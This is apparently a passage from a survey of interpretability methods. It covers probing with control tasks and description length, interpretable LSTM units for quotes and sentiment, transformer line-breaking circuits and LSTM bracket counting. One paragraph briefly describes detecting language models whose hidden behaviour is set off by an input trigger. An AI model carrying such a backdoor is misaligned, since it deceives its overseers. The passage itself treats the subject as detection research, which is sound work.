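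On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe was 97.2 per cent accurate on parts of speech and 71.2 per cent accurate on random tags, which served as a control. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, so the hidden layer added 0.1 points on parts of speech and more than 21 on the random tags. Reducing that layer to ten units lowered accuracy on the random tags to 80.6 per cent, while accuracy on parts of speech fell only to 97.2. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was then the most popular way of constraining a probe, made little difference.

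Hewitt and Liang also applied their test to an untrained bidirectional LSTM. It received ELMo's trained word vectors as input, so only the part that combines words in context was random.

| Source of the states | Linear probe: accuracy | Selectivity | Probe with a hidden layer: accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
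| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

Probes reach almost the same accuracy on ELMo's second layer as on the random network, and the larger probe does slightly worse on ELMo. But both probes have much higher selectivity on ELMo's second layer. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word the network has just read is harder to identify from this layer, so a probe can rely less on word identity and has to use something closer to the part of speech itself.

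Hewitt and Liang found a hint that the larger probe also made different mistakes from the linear probe. It often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, when the correct tag was singular. The linear probe did this much less. They suspect that the larger probe detected signs of a plural and a proper noun separately, then combined them into a category that the network had not assigned to the word.

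But linear probes are not always the better choice. On a harder task, finding each word's parent in the sentence's grammatical tree, probes with hidden layers remained the most accurate even after Hewitt and Liang tuned them for selectivity. Some of the information about the tree may be in a form that simpler probes can't extract, as happened with the GRUs that stored tokens at different scales. But before tuning, the probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3 per cent on the real trees and 93.0 per cent on random ones, which makes that accuracy difficult to interpret.

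In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel and colleagues (2020) agree that probes need a controlled baseline, but object that the control task is nothing like language. It gives a word such as "love" the same tag everywhere, although in real text the word can be a noun or a verb depending on the context. The ideal model for the control task therefore only has to memorize each word's tag, so a probe's score on it may be a poor guide to how much the probe could learn by itself about a task that depends on context.

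*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on random labels is due entirely to the probe. Its probe, which prompts a language model, scored 74.48 per cent on random part-of-speech tags, about 20 points below its score on real ones. By selectivity, it would rank worst of the probes compared, although another of the paper's experiments pointed the other way. A random tag depends only on the word, so a state that makes the word easy to identify also makes the tag easy to learn. Selectivity therefore depends partly on the network, not only on the probe.

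### Counting the cost of learning the labels

A related approach measures how hard it is for a probe to predict the tags from the network's states. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) treats probing as sending a message. Alice and Bob both have the network's states, but only Alice has the tags, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible.

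If the sender and receiver share a probe that gives the right tag a probability p, sending that tag takes −log₂ p bits. That is 1 bit when p is 0.5, about 0.014 bits when p is 0.99, and 6.6 bits when the probe is confidently wrong and p is 0.01. Without a probe, sending any of the 45 tags takes log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits.

Bob doesn't have the probe at the start, though, so the message length must also account for getting it to him. One of Voita and Titov's two methods does this by adding the number of bits needed to describe the probe's weights. Describing a probe that has memorized random tags for thousands of words takes many more bits than describing one that applies a simple rule.

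Their other method, the online code, avoids sending the probe. Alice sends the first 0.1 per cent of the tags at the full price. She and Bob then each train the same probe on those tags, and she uses it to send the next block more cheaply. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the tags. The total length is

L = t₁·log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(block i+1)

where t₁ is the number of tags in the first block, K is the number of possible tags, and p_i is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the right tags in the next one. The total is small only if the probe learns quickly from few examples.

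Voita and Titov used ELMo and the same control task. On the first layer, a probe with two hidden layers scored 97.5 per cent on real tags and 91.9 per cent on random ones. The online code needed 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the random ones, or about 0.1 bits per real tag and a little over half a bit per random tag. On the word vectors beneath the LSTM layers, which contain no context, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3 per cent) than on the real ones (93.7 per cent). The real tags still needed far fewer bits, 173 kilobits against 302 for the random ones.

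The two methods gave similar results, and description length changed little across ten versions of the probe, while comparisons based on accuracy alone were less stable. Description length also helps explain the earlier findings. Zhang and Bowman trained the probe on less data, and Hewitt and Liang used a smaller probe. Both changes made the difference between a regular pattern and a memorized list clearer. Description length accounts for the amount of data and the size of the probe in one number, so researchers no longer have to choose how far to reduce either.

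Pimentel and colleagues start from a different question, which is how much information about a property a state contains. Suppose that a network computes the state h from a sentence s, and that T is a property such as the part of speech of the third word. The mutual information I(T; h) is the number of bits by which knowing h reduces one's uncertainty about T, on average. Anyone who has the sentence can run the network and obtain h, so h can't add anything to what s already provides. Therefore

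I(T; h) ≤ I(T; s)

A state can't hold more information about a property than the sentence the network computed the state from. Training can't raise this limit, and a random network that preserves the whole sentence already reaches it. On this view, it isn't surprising that probes can predict tags well from the states of untrained LSTMs. Anything a trained network adds to the sentence must therefore be a more convenient arrangement of the same information.

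A probe's loss gives a lower bound on the mutual information I(T; h), because a better probe might have extracted more. Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommend the most accurate probe available, however complex it is, whereas Hewitt and Liang's results favour small probes. The advice conflicts because a complex probe gives a better estimate of how much information is present, while a simple one better tests how easily something else could extract it.

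Ease of extraction matters in a language model because the output layer is linear up to the softmax, so it could directly use whatever a linear probe finds in the top hidden state. Pimentel and colleagues ran their experiments on BERT, a transformer, but the inequality holds for any network that computes its states from the sentence alone.

### Information that the network does not use

A property can be easy to extract from a network without influencing what the network does. It may be only a by-product, as sentence length is in averaged word vectors.

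Ravichander and colleagues tested this in 2021 with encoders, including bidirectional LSTMs, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They arranged the training data so that a property such as tense did not help with this task. Probes still identified the property from the encoders' vectors with accuracy well above chance. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the encoders received as input and simply passed on.

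To find out whether a network depends on a property, one can remove the property and measure the damage. Elazar and colleagues did this in 2021 and called the method amnesic probing. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, set out the procedure. A linear probe for a property with two values, such as singular and plural, has a weight vector w, and it decides between the values according to how far the state h extends in the direction of w. Subtracting that part of the state gives

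h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²)·w

For example, if h = (2, 1) and w = (1, 1), then h·w = 3 and ‖w‖² = 2, so h̃ = (2, 1) − 1.5·(1, 1) = (0.5, −0.5). Now h̃·w = 0, so the probe can no longer detect the property. Another probe may still find it in a different direction, so the researcher trains a new probe on the altered states, removes its direction too, and repeats this until linear probes can't detect the property. The network then continues its computation from the altered states.

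Elazar and colleagues applied this to BERT. They found that a probe's accuracy on a property was a poor guide to how much removing that property worsened the model's predictions.

Neither outcome of such a test is conclusive. If the predictions get worse, it may be because the removed directions also carried other information, since removing part of speech is likely to remove some information about the words themselves. If the predictions don't change, the network may have a second copy of the information, or a nonlinear form of it that the procedure didn't remove. Barez and colleagues describe a complementary test, activation patching, which takes the part of the state that a probe reads when the network runs on one input and copies it into the network's run on another. If the output shifts to match the first input, that part of the state is enough to change the network's behaviour. Giulianelli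 and colleagues had already used a probe to edit the hidden states of LSTM language models in 2018.

### Probing in 2026

Surveys now call for separate evidence that a property can be decoded from a model and that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues consider probes suitable for showing that information is present, comparing layers and suggesting hypotheses, but not for claiming that a model uses a property. They also warn against concluding from low accuracy that a property is absent. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for large language models, recommends using probes to choose which parts of a network to examine, then intervening to test whether those parts matter.

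For some purposes it is enough to know that information is present. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 study of language models whose hidden behaviour appears when the input contains a trigger. Simple linear detectors distinguished inputs with the trigger from inputs without it almost perfectly, scoring above 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. A warning system can use such a signal whether or not the signal causes the behaviour.

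Researchers still use control tasks and adapt them to the shortcuts a probe might use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes on two transformers, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, predict whether patching in a hidden state from the model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes outperformed this control, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA and 0.263 for Qwen on the same kind of scale.

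*Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) reverses the direction of prediction. Its encoding probe uses linear regression to predict the network's state from known properties, such as a word's part of speech, its place in the parse tree and a vector for its meaning. The researchers measure the share of the variation in the states that the regression fails to explain, then leave out one group of properties and fit the regression again. If leaving out the grammatical properties raises the unexplained share from 60 to 64 per cent, for example, then grammar explains 4 per cent of the total variation beyond what the other properties explain.

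An encoding probe puts different properties on a common scale, which ordinary probes can't do. On wav2vec2, a transformer for speech, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5 per cent accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3 per cent, after an adjustment for unequal class sizes. Yet speech sounds seemed to matter more to the network's states, because leaving them out worsened the encoding probe's predictions more than leaving out the speaker did.

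The method also addresses the concern behind Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, that a probe for grammar may rely on word identity. In BERT, word vectors accounted for more of the variation than grammatical properties did, but removing the grammatical properties while keeping the word vectors still made the predictions worse. Some of the grammatical information is therefore more than a by-product of which words are in the sentence. The size of each contribution depends on which properties the researchers include and how much detail they use to describe them, and the regression misses nonlinear relations. Shen and colleagues also stress that they only observe the states, so they can't establish that BERT uses the grammar it encodes.

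## Cells that track quotation marks, brackets and line length

Researchers who use probes have to choose a property in advance. In 2015, Karpathy and colleagues instead trained LSTMs to predict the next character of a text, then watched single units as the network processed text to see what each one tracked.

### Colouring text by a unit's memory

The researchers trained separate models on two texts. The first, Tolstoy's *War and Peace*, has 3.3 million characters and is almost entirely plain English prose. The second, the source code of the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system), has 6.2 million characters and is full of brackets, comments and indented blocks.

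To display a unit, they coloured each character of a passage according to tanh(c), where c is the unit's memory value at that point. Blue meant a value near +1 and red a value near −1. Their best LSTMs contained units with these patterns:

- Line length: the value starts high after a line break and falls slowly with each character until the next one.
- Quotation: the unit switches on inside quotation marks.
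- Conditions: the unit switches on inside the parentheses that follow "if" in computer code.
- Strings and comments: the unit switches on inside a string of text or a programmer's comment.
- Indentation: the value grows as the code is indented more deeply.

The quotation unit stayed on through a passage of about 230 characters, even though training sent corrections back through at most 100 characters. An error at the closing mark of such a long quotation therefore can't directly change how the network handles the opening one. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that the unit developed on quotations shorter than 100 characters and then worked on longer ones too.

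The LSTM's equations make this plausible, because the network applies the same weights at every step. To keep its value without renewing it, the unit would need a forget gate very close to 1 on ordinary characters, since even 0.99 would leave only 10 per cent of the value after 230 characters. The unit could instead have renewed its value along the way, and the colours don't show which it did.

Early in training, the LSTM's predictions resembled those of a network that used only the last character. They then came to resemble those of networks that used the last two, three and four characters. This is only weak evidence that the LSTM learns short patterns first, because these distances are all much shorter than a quotation.

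### A quotation unit built by hand

Karpathy and colleagues say it is simple to write down weights that make a unit track quotations. To their knowledge, nobody had shown that training on real text would produce such a unit. The unit should keep its value on ordinary characters, with a forget gate of f = 1 and an input gate of i = 0. At a quotation mark, it should overwrite that value with 1 if the text is now inside a quotation and 0 if it is outside.

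An LSTM unit can easily track whether text is inside quotation marks if the opening and closing marks are different characters, as in printed books. The unit writes 1 at an opening mark and 0 at a closing mark, so it needs only the current character to decide what to write. Many plain text files use the same straight mark for both, so the unit also needs its previous value in order to change 0 to 1 or 1 to 0 when it reads the mark.

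Suppose the gates and the candidate value depended only on the current character. They would then have the same values F, I and G at every quotation mark, and the update would be

c_t = F·c_(t−1) + I·G

Since F is positive, a larger old value always gives a larger new value, but flipping requires the larger old value, 1, to give the smaller new value, 0. The update at the mark therefore requires information about the unit's current state. In the standard LSTM, the gates don't receive the cell state directly, so this information has to come through the previous hidden state, h_(t−1).

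The following settings work. The candidate value and the output gate stay close to 1 throughout, and the other two gates are

- on an ordinary character: f = σ(10) and i = σ(−10 − 13·h_(t−1))
- at a quotation mark: f = σ(−10) and i = σ(5 − 13·h_(t−1))

| Point in the text | f | i | c_t | h_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| Opening mark | 0.000 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.76 |
| 230 ordinary characters later | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
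| Closing mark | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.01 |
| Next opening mark | 0.000 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.76 |

At the opening mark, h_(t−1) is 0, so the input gate opens and the unit stores a value near 1. At the closing mark, h_(t−1) is 0.75 and the input gate stays shut, so the unit erases its old value and writes almost nothing new. The output gate must be open just before the closing mark. Otherwise, h_(t−1) would be near 0 and the unit would store a value near 1 again. A network could also use two units, with one supplying the other's state.

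The hand-built unit makes mistakes on real novels. When a speech runs over several paragraphs, English printers usually put an opening mark at the start of each paragraph but a closing mark only at the end of the last. The opening mark of the second paragraph would switch the unit off. A trained network could avoid this by also using the line break, but Karpathy and colleagues showed their unit's values but not its weights, so it isn't clear how their unit handles these speeches.

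They did measure how often the gates in general were saturated on test text, counting a gate as saturated if its value was below 0.1 or above 0.9. Many forget gates were often above 0.9, and a few almost always were. That threshold is loose, however, since a cell whose forget gate stayed at 0.91 would not hold a value for long. No output gate was consistently open or shut, so the trained units differ in at least that respect from the one described above. Gates in the first layer were saturated much less often than those in higher layers, and the researchers could not explain why.

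### Predictions at brackets and line breaks

If the network uses such long-lasting information, it should do better than a model with a short memory, especially on characters that depend on distant text. Karpathy and colleagues compared their networks with an n-gram model that used the previous 20 characters. The table gives the average loss on test text, where lower is better.

| Model | *War and Peace* | Linux code |
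|---|---|---|
| 20-gram | 1.195 | 0.889 |
| Best LSTM | 1.082 | 0.840 |
| Best GRU | 1.077 | 0.829 |

The paper's best recurrent network on *War and Peace* was a GRU with a loss of 1.077, although the units the paper shows came from LSTMs. The best LSTM's loss was 0.005 higher, a difference only slightly larger than the uncertainty in each figure, so it is no reason to prefer either type. Both did clearly better than the 20-gram model, whose file took up 3 gigabytes, compared with at most 11 megabytes for a network. This comparison may be somewhat unfair, because the 20-gram model estimated the probabilities of rare sequences with a method designed for words. Karpathy and colleagues therefore treat the averages as weak evidence that their networks use more than 20 characters.

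On the Linux code, the LSTM was much better than the 20-gram model at predicting brackets, spaces and other blank characters. On *War and Peace*, it was much better at predicting line breaks, which come about every 70 characters. The previous line break is usually too far back to be in the 20-gram model's context, so that model can't use the length of the current line in its predictions. The LSTM's line-length unit tracks this length.

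The researchers looked more closely at the closing brace, "}", which ends a block of code in the C programming language. The matching opening brace may be tens or hundreds of characters earlier. They grouped closing braces by this distance and calculated the average probability that each model assigned to the closing brace. At distances of up to 20 characters, the LSTM was only slightly better than the 20-gram model. Beyond that, the 20-gram model's average stayed roughly constant, reflecting how predictable a closing brace is from the nearby text alone. The LSTM's advantage grew clearly up to about 60 characters and then slowly declined.

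The network does use text from well before the last 20 characters, but less reliably as the distance increases, so a unit that holds steady for 230 characters in one passage is a poor guide to how well the network does on average. Braces are also harder to track than quotation marks because they can be nested, so a unit with only two states isn't enough. The result also doesn't prove that the LSTM stores the opening brace itself. Programmers indent the code inside braces, and the network could predict many closing braces from a line being indented less than the one before.

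Long-range information also explains only part of the difference between good and poor models. Karpathy and colleagues counted an error whenever a model assigned the correct character a probability below 0.5. Their best LSTM made about 140,000 errors on *War and Peace*, and a network with one twenty-sixth as many weights made about 184,000. Of the 44,000 errors that the larger network avoided, 81 per cent were on characters that an n-gram model with at most nine characters of context could predict, so the extra capacity mostly improved short-range predictions.

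### Searching for units with a tool

Reading coloured text is a slow way to find units in a network that has hundreds of them. Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016), in *LSTMVis*, present an interactive tool that starts from a piece of text. The user marks a phrase, such as "a little prince", and sets a threshold ℓ. For a phrase that runs from step a to step b, the tool finds the set of units

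S = {units whose value is at least ℓ at every step from a to b}

Raising ℓ from 0.3 to 0.6 leaves fewer units. The user can also require the units to be below ℓ just before or after the phrase, which removes those that are on most of the time. The tool then searches the rest of the text for the passages where the most of these units are on, ranking tied passages by how few other units are on. It shows the 50 best matches, with labels such as parts of speech if the user supplies them.

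Strobelt and colleagues first tried this on an artificial language of parentheses and digits, in which the parentheses nest at most four levels deep and each digit gives the current level. They trained an LSTM language model on it and selected the start of a stretch at level four. Several units were active there, and the matches were other level-four stretches of various lengths.

The tool's developers then used a word-level LSTM trained on newspaper articles. When they selected the noun phrase "a very marked improvement", the tool returned only other noun phrases, which began with different words. They acknowledge that the tool can't confirm that the model distinguishes noun phrases from verb phrases, so they checked this separately. They recorded which units were on for every labelled phrase in part of the corpus and found that these patterns were enough to separate the two kinds.

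LSTMs trained on text mostly stored information in groups of units. Strobelt and colleagues report that single units in these models were rarely meaningful, except for a few that tracked quotation marks, brackets and commas. They more often found meaningful single units in a model trained on the chords of pop songs, where a unit might switch on at the start of a common chord progression and off when the progression resolved. The quotation and bracket units may therefore be unusual, and poor evidence of how an LSTM stores most of its information.

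### Units for sentiment and for the ends of words

Two later studies found single units that track properties less visible in the text. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a language model on 82 million Amazon product reviews to predict one byte at a time (for English text, one character). The model was a multiplicative LSTM, a variant of the standard design, with 4,096 units. They then trained a linear classifier on its final cell states to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. One unit contributed far more to the classification than the rest.

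A simple threshold on that unit's value classified 92.30 per cent of IMDB film reviews correctly, and a classifier that used all 4,096 units reached 92.88 per cent. Radford and colleagues conclude that this one unit held almost everything the model retained about sentiment. The scores show that the other units add little to it, but the researchers don't report how well the other 4,095 do without it, so some of them may hold the same information.

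Unlike Karpathy's group, Radford and colleagues also intervened, holding the unit at +1 or −1 while the model generated text. The model wrote favourable reviews with the unit at +1 and unfavourable ones at −1. Some of the unfavourable reviews also contained praise, possibly because the training data had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. The evidence is a set of sample reviews rather than a measured success rate, but it shows that the unit influences what the model writes.

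It is an open question why one unit holds so much information. Radford and colleagues suggest that this may be a result of the LSTM's gates. Each gate multiplies a single coordinate, so the network can keep or erase one unit's value without affecting the others. To keep or erase information spread across a hundred units, a hundred gates would have to act together. This explanation would also apply to the quotation unit, but Radford and colleagues didn't test it.

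In *Indicatements that character language models learn English morpho-syntactic units and regularities*, Kementchedjhieva and Lopez (2018) studied a much smaller LSTM, with 256 units, trained on 7 million characters of Wikipedia. The title comes from words the model invented, such as "indicatement" and "breaked", by attaching real endings to verbs that don't take them. They looked for a unit that might explain how the model identified where a word could be divided into morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of words.

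Kementchedjhieva and Lopez found a unit whose activity tended to peak at the ends of words. It also peaked inside longer words, after "it" in "its" and after "according" in "accordingly". They think the unit more likely marks the end of a familiar sequence than predicts a space, because its activity had a correlation of only 0.08 with the model's probability for a space, and it didn't peak after a closing bracket, where a space is likely.

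A probe, a second LSTM trained to mark morpheme boundaries from the language model's states, supported this account. Its F1 score combines the share of marked boundaries that were correct with the share of true boundaries that it found. The score was 68.9 where a word could have ended, as in "drink+ing", but only 27.6 where none could, as in "dis+like". The probe also wrongly divided "antenna" after "ant". So the model seems to have learned morphemes mostly by recognizing words inside other words. This works well in English, but may not in languages whose word parts rarely stand alone.

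### The weakness of chosen examples

Researchers picked most of these units by eye. Karpathy and colleagues displayed a few examples and did not report how many units they inspected or what share they could interpret. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez judged about 40 of their 256 units to be meaningful, which leaves more than 80 per cent unexplained. They judged each unit by the five places, out of roughly 6 million in the training text, where it was most active. Those five places can suggest what a unit responds to, but not what it does in the rest of the text.

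Searching through many units also makes chance matches more likely. If each unrelated unit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing to track the quotations in a short passage, a search through 1,000 such units will find one match on average. A unit that switches cleanly at both ends of a 230-character quotation is less likely to be a chance match, but one passage still isn't enough to test it.

A better test would measure the unit over the whole text. Suppose that 20 per cent of the characters are inside quotations, and that a unit is on for 95 per cent of these and 10 per cent of the others. This unit could look almost perfect in a chosen passage. But of all the characters in the text, 19 per cent are inside quotations with the unit on and 8 per cent are outside with it on, so about 30 per cent of the characters that turn it on are outside quotations. Karpathy and colleagues published no such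 figures for their units.

They didn't ablate the units either. The LSTM's advantage on brackets and line breaks shows that the network as a whole uses distant text, but other units may supply this information as well as, or instead of, the displayed ones. Researchers later ablated single units in a language model, but those units tracked grammatical number.

It is also unclear how often training produces the same units. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez say they were lucky to train a model with such a clear word unit, and that the finding needs testing for reliability. They cite work in which otherwise identical networks processed their input quite differently because they started from different random weights. Every run may learn the same information, but store it in a single unit in some cases and spread it across several in others.

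### The same quantities in transformers

Two recent studies examined line length, quotation marks and brackets in transformers, and tested their explanations by intervening. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026, first published online in October 2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks. They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model predicted the breaks correctly.

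Predicting line breaks is harder for Claude than it was for Karpathy's LSTM. The LSTM read one character at a time from a book whose lines were all about the same length, so a unit that counted down at a steady rate was enough. Claude reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the input doesn't include their lengths in characters. Claude has to learn the length of each token, add up the lengths, work out the line width from earlier lines and decide whether the next word will fit. If a line of at most 50 characters already has 42, a space and "tin" will fit, but a space and "aluminum" won't.

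Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's internal states for each character count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lay along a twisting curve. Six directions captured 95 per cent of the variation among the averages, and no single unit held the count. Using a dictionary method, which breaks states down into patterns that are rarely active, they found ten patterns along this curve. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, so the model could represent a count by how strongly neighbouring patterns were active.

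The curve makes it easier to compare the count with the line width. A transformer's attention heads compare two positions by multiplying their vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. If the count and the width were single numbers, the result would be their product, which keeps rising along the line instead of peaking near the end. With curves, the model can rotate one so that it lines up with the other when the count is slightly below the width. Several heads do this with different offsets, and together they estimate how many characters remain.

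The model does not store the count along one line, yet a linear probe, which reads a single direction, predicted the count with an R² of 0.985 (1 would be perfect). Anyone relying on the probe's accuracy alone would have misunderstood how the model represents the count.

To test whether the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues ablated the directions that contain it. This made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the average state for one count with the average for another also changed whether the model broke the line. Inserting "@@", which marks positions in lists of code changes, disrupted line breaking too. Some attention heads that normally attend to the previous line break then attended to the "@@" as well, and the model no longer favoured the right break. Most of the 180 two-character sequences they tried had only a moderate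 effect.

Their experience also suggests a limit to choosing units by eye. They had found dozens of patterns that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, but they couldn't tell how the patterns differed by reading examples of text that activated them. The differences became clear only when they ran the model on artificial text whose line width they controlled.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025) made transformers easier to study by forcing most of their weights to be zero. They trained these models on Python code and, for each of 20 small tasks, searched for the smallest part of the network that could do it. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that had opened it. The part they found for this task had only 12 components and 9 connections.

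An early layer of the transformer computes two values at the opening mark. The first indicates a quotation mark, and the second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. When the string has to be closed, an attention head uses the first value to find the opening mark and copies the second. Unlike an LSTM, the transformer therefore doesn't need to carry the information through the quotation. The task tests only which mark to use, not whether a string is open.

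Gao and colleagues confirmed that these small circuits were sufficient and necessary for the task. Performance stayed intact when they froze everything else at its average value, but dropped severely when they removed the circuit. They also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, along with a way to translate between their internal states. When they changed the kind of quotation mark represented in the sparse model and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce a single mark where a double one was right. But some parts of the quotation circuit had other roles in the wider training data, so an explanation that holds on the task may be incomplete elsewhere.

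Another task was to decide whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. The model marks every opening bracket and averages these marks over all the tokens so far. A later attention head produces two closing brackets if the average is high enough. The average measures depth only approximately, because it falls as the list gets longer. Two opening brackets over 40 tokens give an average of 0.05, while one over 10 tokens gives 0.1, so a long nested list can seem shallower than a short flat one.

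Gao and colleagues used this to predict when the model would fail. Putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list made the model close the list twice, and lengthening a nested list made the model close it only once. Ordinary transformers of similar ability, trained without forcing weights to zero, also failed on long lists.

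## How an LSTM counts brackets, and where counting fails

The transformer that Gao and colleagues studied could only estimate how deeply a list was nested, because it averaged over the brackets instead of counting them. An LSTM can keep an exact count in a single unit. To test whether trained LSTMs do this, researchers mostly use bracket strings from artificial languages called Dyck languages. Dyck-1 contains all balanced strings of "(" and ")". A string is balanced if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones and, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. Dyck-2 adds "[" and "]", and each closing bracket must match the most recent unclosed opening bracket. So "([])" belongs to Dyck-2, but "([)]" does not.

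### A counter from one unit

With the forget gate f and the input gate i both at 1, the LSTM's update rule reduces to c_t = c_(t−1) + g, where g is the candidate value. If the weights make g equal +1 at "(" and −1 at ")", the memory value is the number of unclosed brackets. With the output gate also at 1, the unit passes on tanh(c). The string "(()())" gives these values:

| Symbol | ( | ( | ) | ( | ) | ) |
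|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| c | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| tanh(c) | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0 |

To predict which symbols can come next, the network only has to detect whether the count is zero. An opening bracket is always possible, a closing bracket is possible if the count is above zero, and the string can end only if the count is zero. Since tanh(0) is 0 and tanh(1) is already 0.76, the output layer can easily separate the two cases.

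The depth itself is much harder to read from the hidden state. Depths 1, 2 and 3 give values of 0.76, 0.96 and 0.995, and from depth 10 onwards 32-bit arithmetic rounds the value to exactly 1. The cell state still holds the full count, so the unit can count down correctly. But the gates and the output layer receive only the hidden state, so they get the same value from this unit at depth 12 as at depth 20. Karpathy and colleagues coloured real text by tanh(c), and on that scale this counter would look much like a unit that simply switches on inside brackets.

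The sigmoid function never reaches 1, so an exact counter also depends on rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, a gate rounds to 1 once its input is above about 17, which takes large weights. Researchers call such a gate saturated. Karpathy and colleagues used the word much more loosely, with a threshold of 0.9.

### Why other recurrent networks lose count

Old proofs show that recurrent networks can compute anything a computer can, but they assume infinitely precise numbers and unlimited time. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, considered networks as engineers use them, with limited precision and one update per symbol. They showed that an LSTM can count without a fixed bound under these conditions, while a GRU or a simple recurrent network can't.

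The difference comes from the update rules. A simple network applies tanh to its whole state at every step. Suppose one of its units counts by adding 0.1 for each opening bracket, so that h_t = tanh(h_(t−1) + 0.1). The unit reaches 0.59 after ten brackets and 0.61 after twenty, and is still at 0.61 after a hundred. A smaller step would delay this plateau but not prevent it.

The GRU's rule is h_t = z·h_(t−1) + (1−z)·u, where the gate z is between 0 and 1 and the new value u is between −1 and 1. The result is a weighted average of the old and new values, so it always stays between −1 and 1, and adding more of the new value means keeping less of the old one. The LSTM has separate forget and input gates, which can both be 1, and it applies tanh only to the copy of its memory that it passes on, so the memory itself can grow by a full step each time. According to *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*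 (2023), people often regard the GRU as an equivalent of the LSTM that needs less computation, which makes this difference more surprising.

Counting to n takes about log₂ n bits, so the precision an LSTM needs to count without a fixed bound grows slowly with the length of the string. A 32-bit floating-point number can count in steps of 1 only up to about 16.8 million. This limit rarely matters in practice, but a GRU's values must stay between −1 and 1, so they become too close to distinguish much sooner.

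Weiss and colleagues also trained networks on strings of the form aⁿbⁿ (n copies of "a" followed by n copies of "b"). Gers and Schmidhuber had already shown in 2001 that LSTMs could learn these strings, as well as aⁿbⁿcⁿ, which requires two counters. Earlier work had mostly used simple recurrent networks. Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019) recount in *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* that those networks could not generalize far beyond the strings they were trained on.

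Weiss and colleagues trained networks with ten units on strings with n up to 100. The LSTM was reliable up to n = 256, and a plot of its memory showed units whose values rose on each "a" and fell on each "b". The GRU had no clear counting units and made mistakes within the training range, accepting one "b" too many once n was above 38.

Beyond n = 256, the LSTM rejected aⁿbⁿ and accepted aⁿbⁿ⁺¹ instead. Weiss and colleagues explain that its gates were not fully saturated, so a unit might go up by 0.99 for each "a" and down by 0.98 for each "b". After 98 copies of each letter, the unit would then have 0.98 left, enough for one more "b".

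### Why two types of bracket need a stack

Two counters, one for each type of bracket, can't replace matching, because they record how many brackets of each type are open but not the order in which they were opened. Both "([])" and "([)]" bring the counters back to zero, although only the first is correct. The problem arises before the string ends. After "([" both counters are at 1, and the only closing bracket allowed is "]". After "[(" both are also at 1, but the only closing bracket allowed is ")".

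A stack does record the order. It is a list that changes only at one end. Each opening bracket goes on top, and each closing bracket removes the top item, which it must match. For "([])" the stack goes from "(" to "([", back to "(", and then to empty.

A counting argument shows that adding more counters doesn't help. There are 2^m strings of m opening brackets of two types, and each needs a different continuation to close it. A machine with k counters and |Q| other internal states can be in at most |Q|·(2m+1)^k configurations after m symbols. With two counters, ten states and m = 20, that is at most 16,810 configurations for 1,048,576 strings. Some strings must therefore leave the machine in the same configuration, and it will treat them alike. Weiss and colleagues used this argument for palindromes, and it also applies to Dyck-2.

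In *A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures*, Merrill, Weiss and colleagues (2020) found a matching limit for saturated LSTMs, in which every gate is exactly 0 or 1. Their memory grows only with the logarithm of the string's length. This is enough for counters, but a stack needs memory proportional to its depth. Saturated GRUs and simple recurrent networks have the same amount of memory however long the string is.

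An unsaturated network could store a stack in the digits of one number, much as the small GRUs of Csordás and colleagues stored tokens at ever smaller scales. But each new item uses up some precision. In one well-known scheme that Weiss and colleagues discuss, a 32-bit number holds only about 15 items.

### One type of bracket and two

For each language, Suzgun and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 strings of 2 to 50 symbols, then tested them on 5,000 new strings of the same lengths and 5,000 strings of 52 to 100 symbols. After each symbol, the network had to predict the set of symbols that could come next, and a string counted as correct only if every prediction in it was right.

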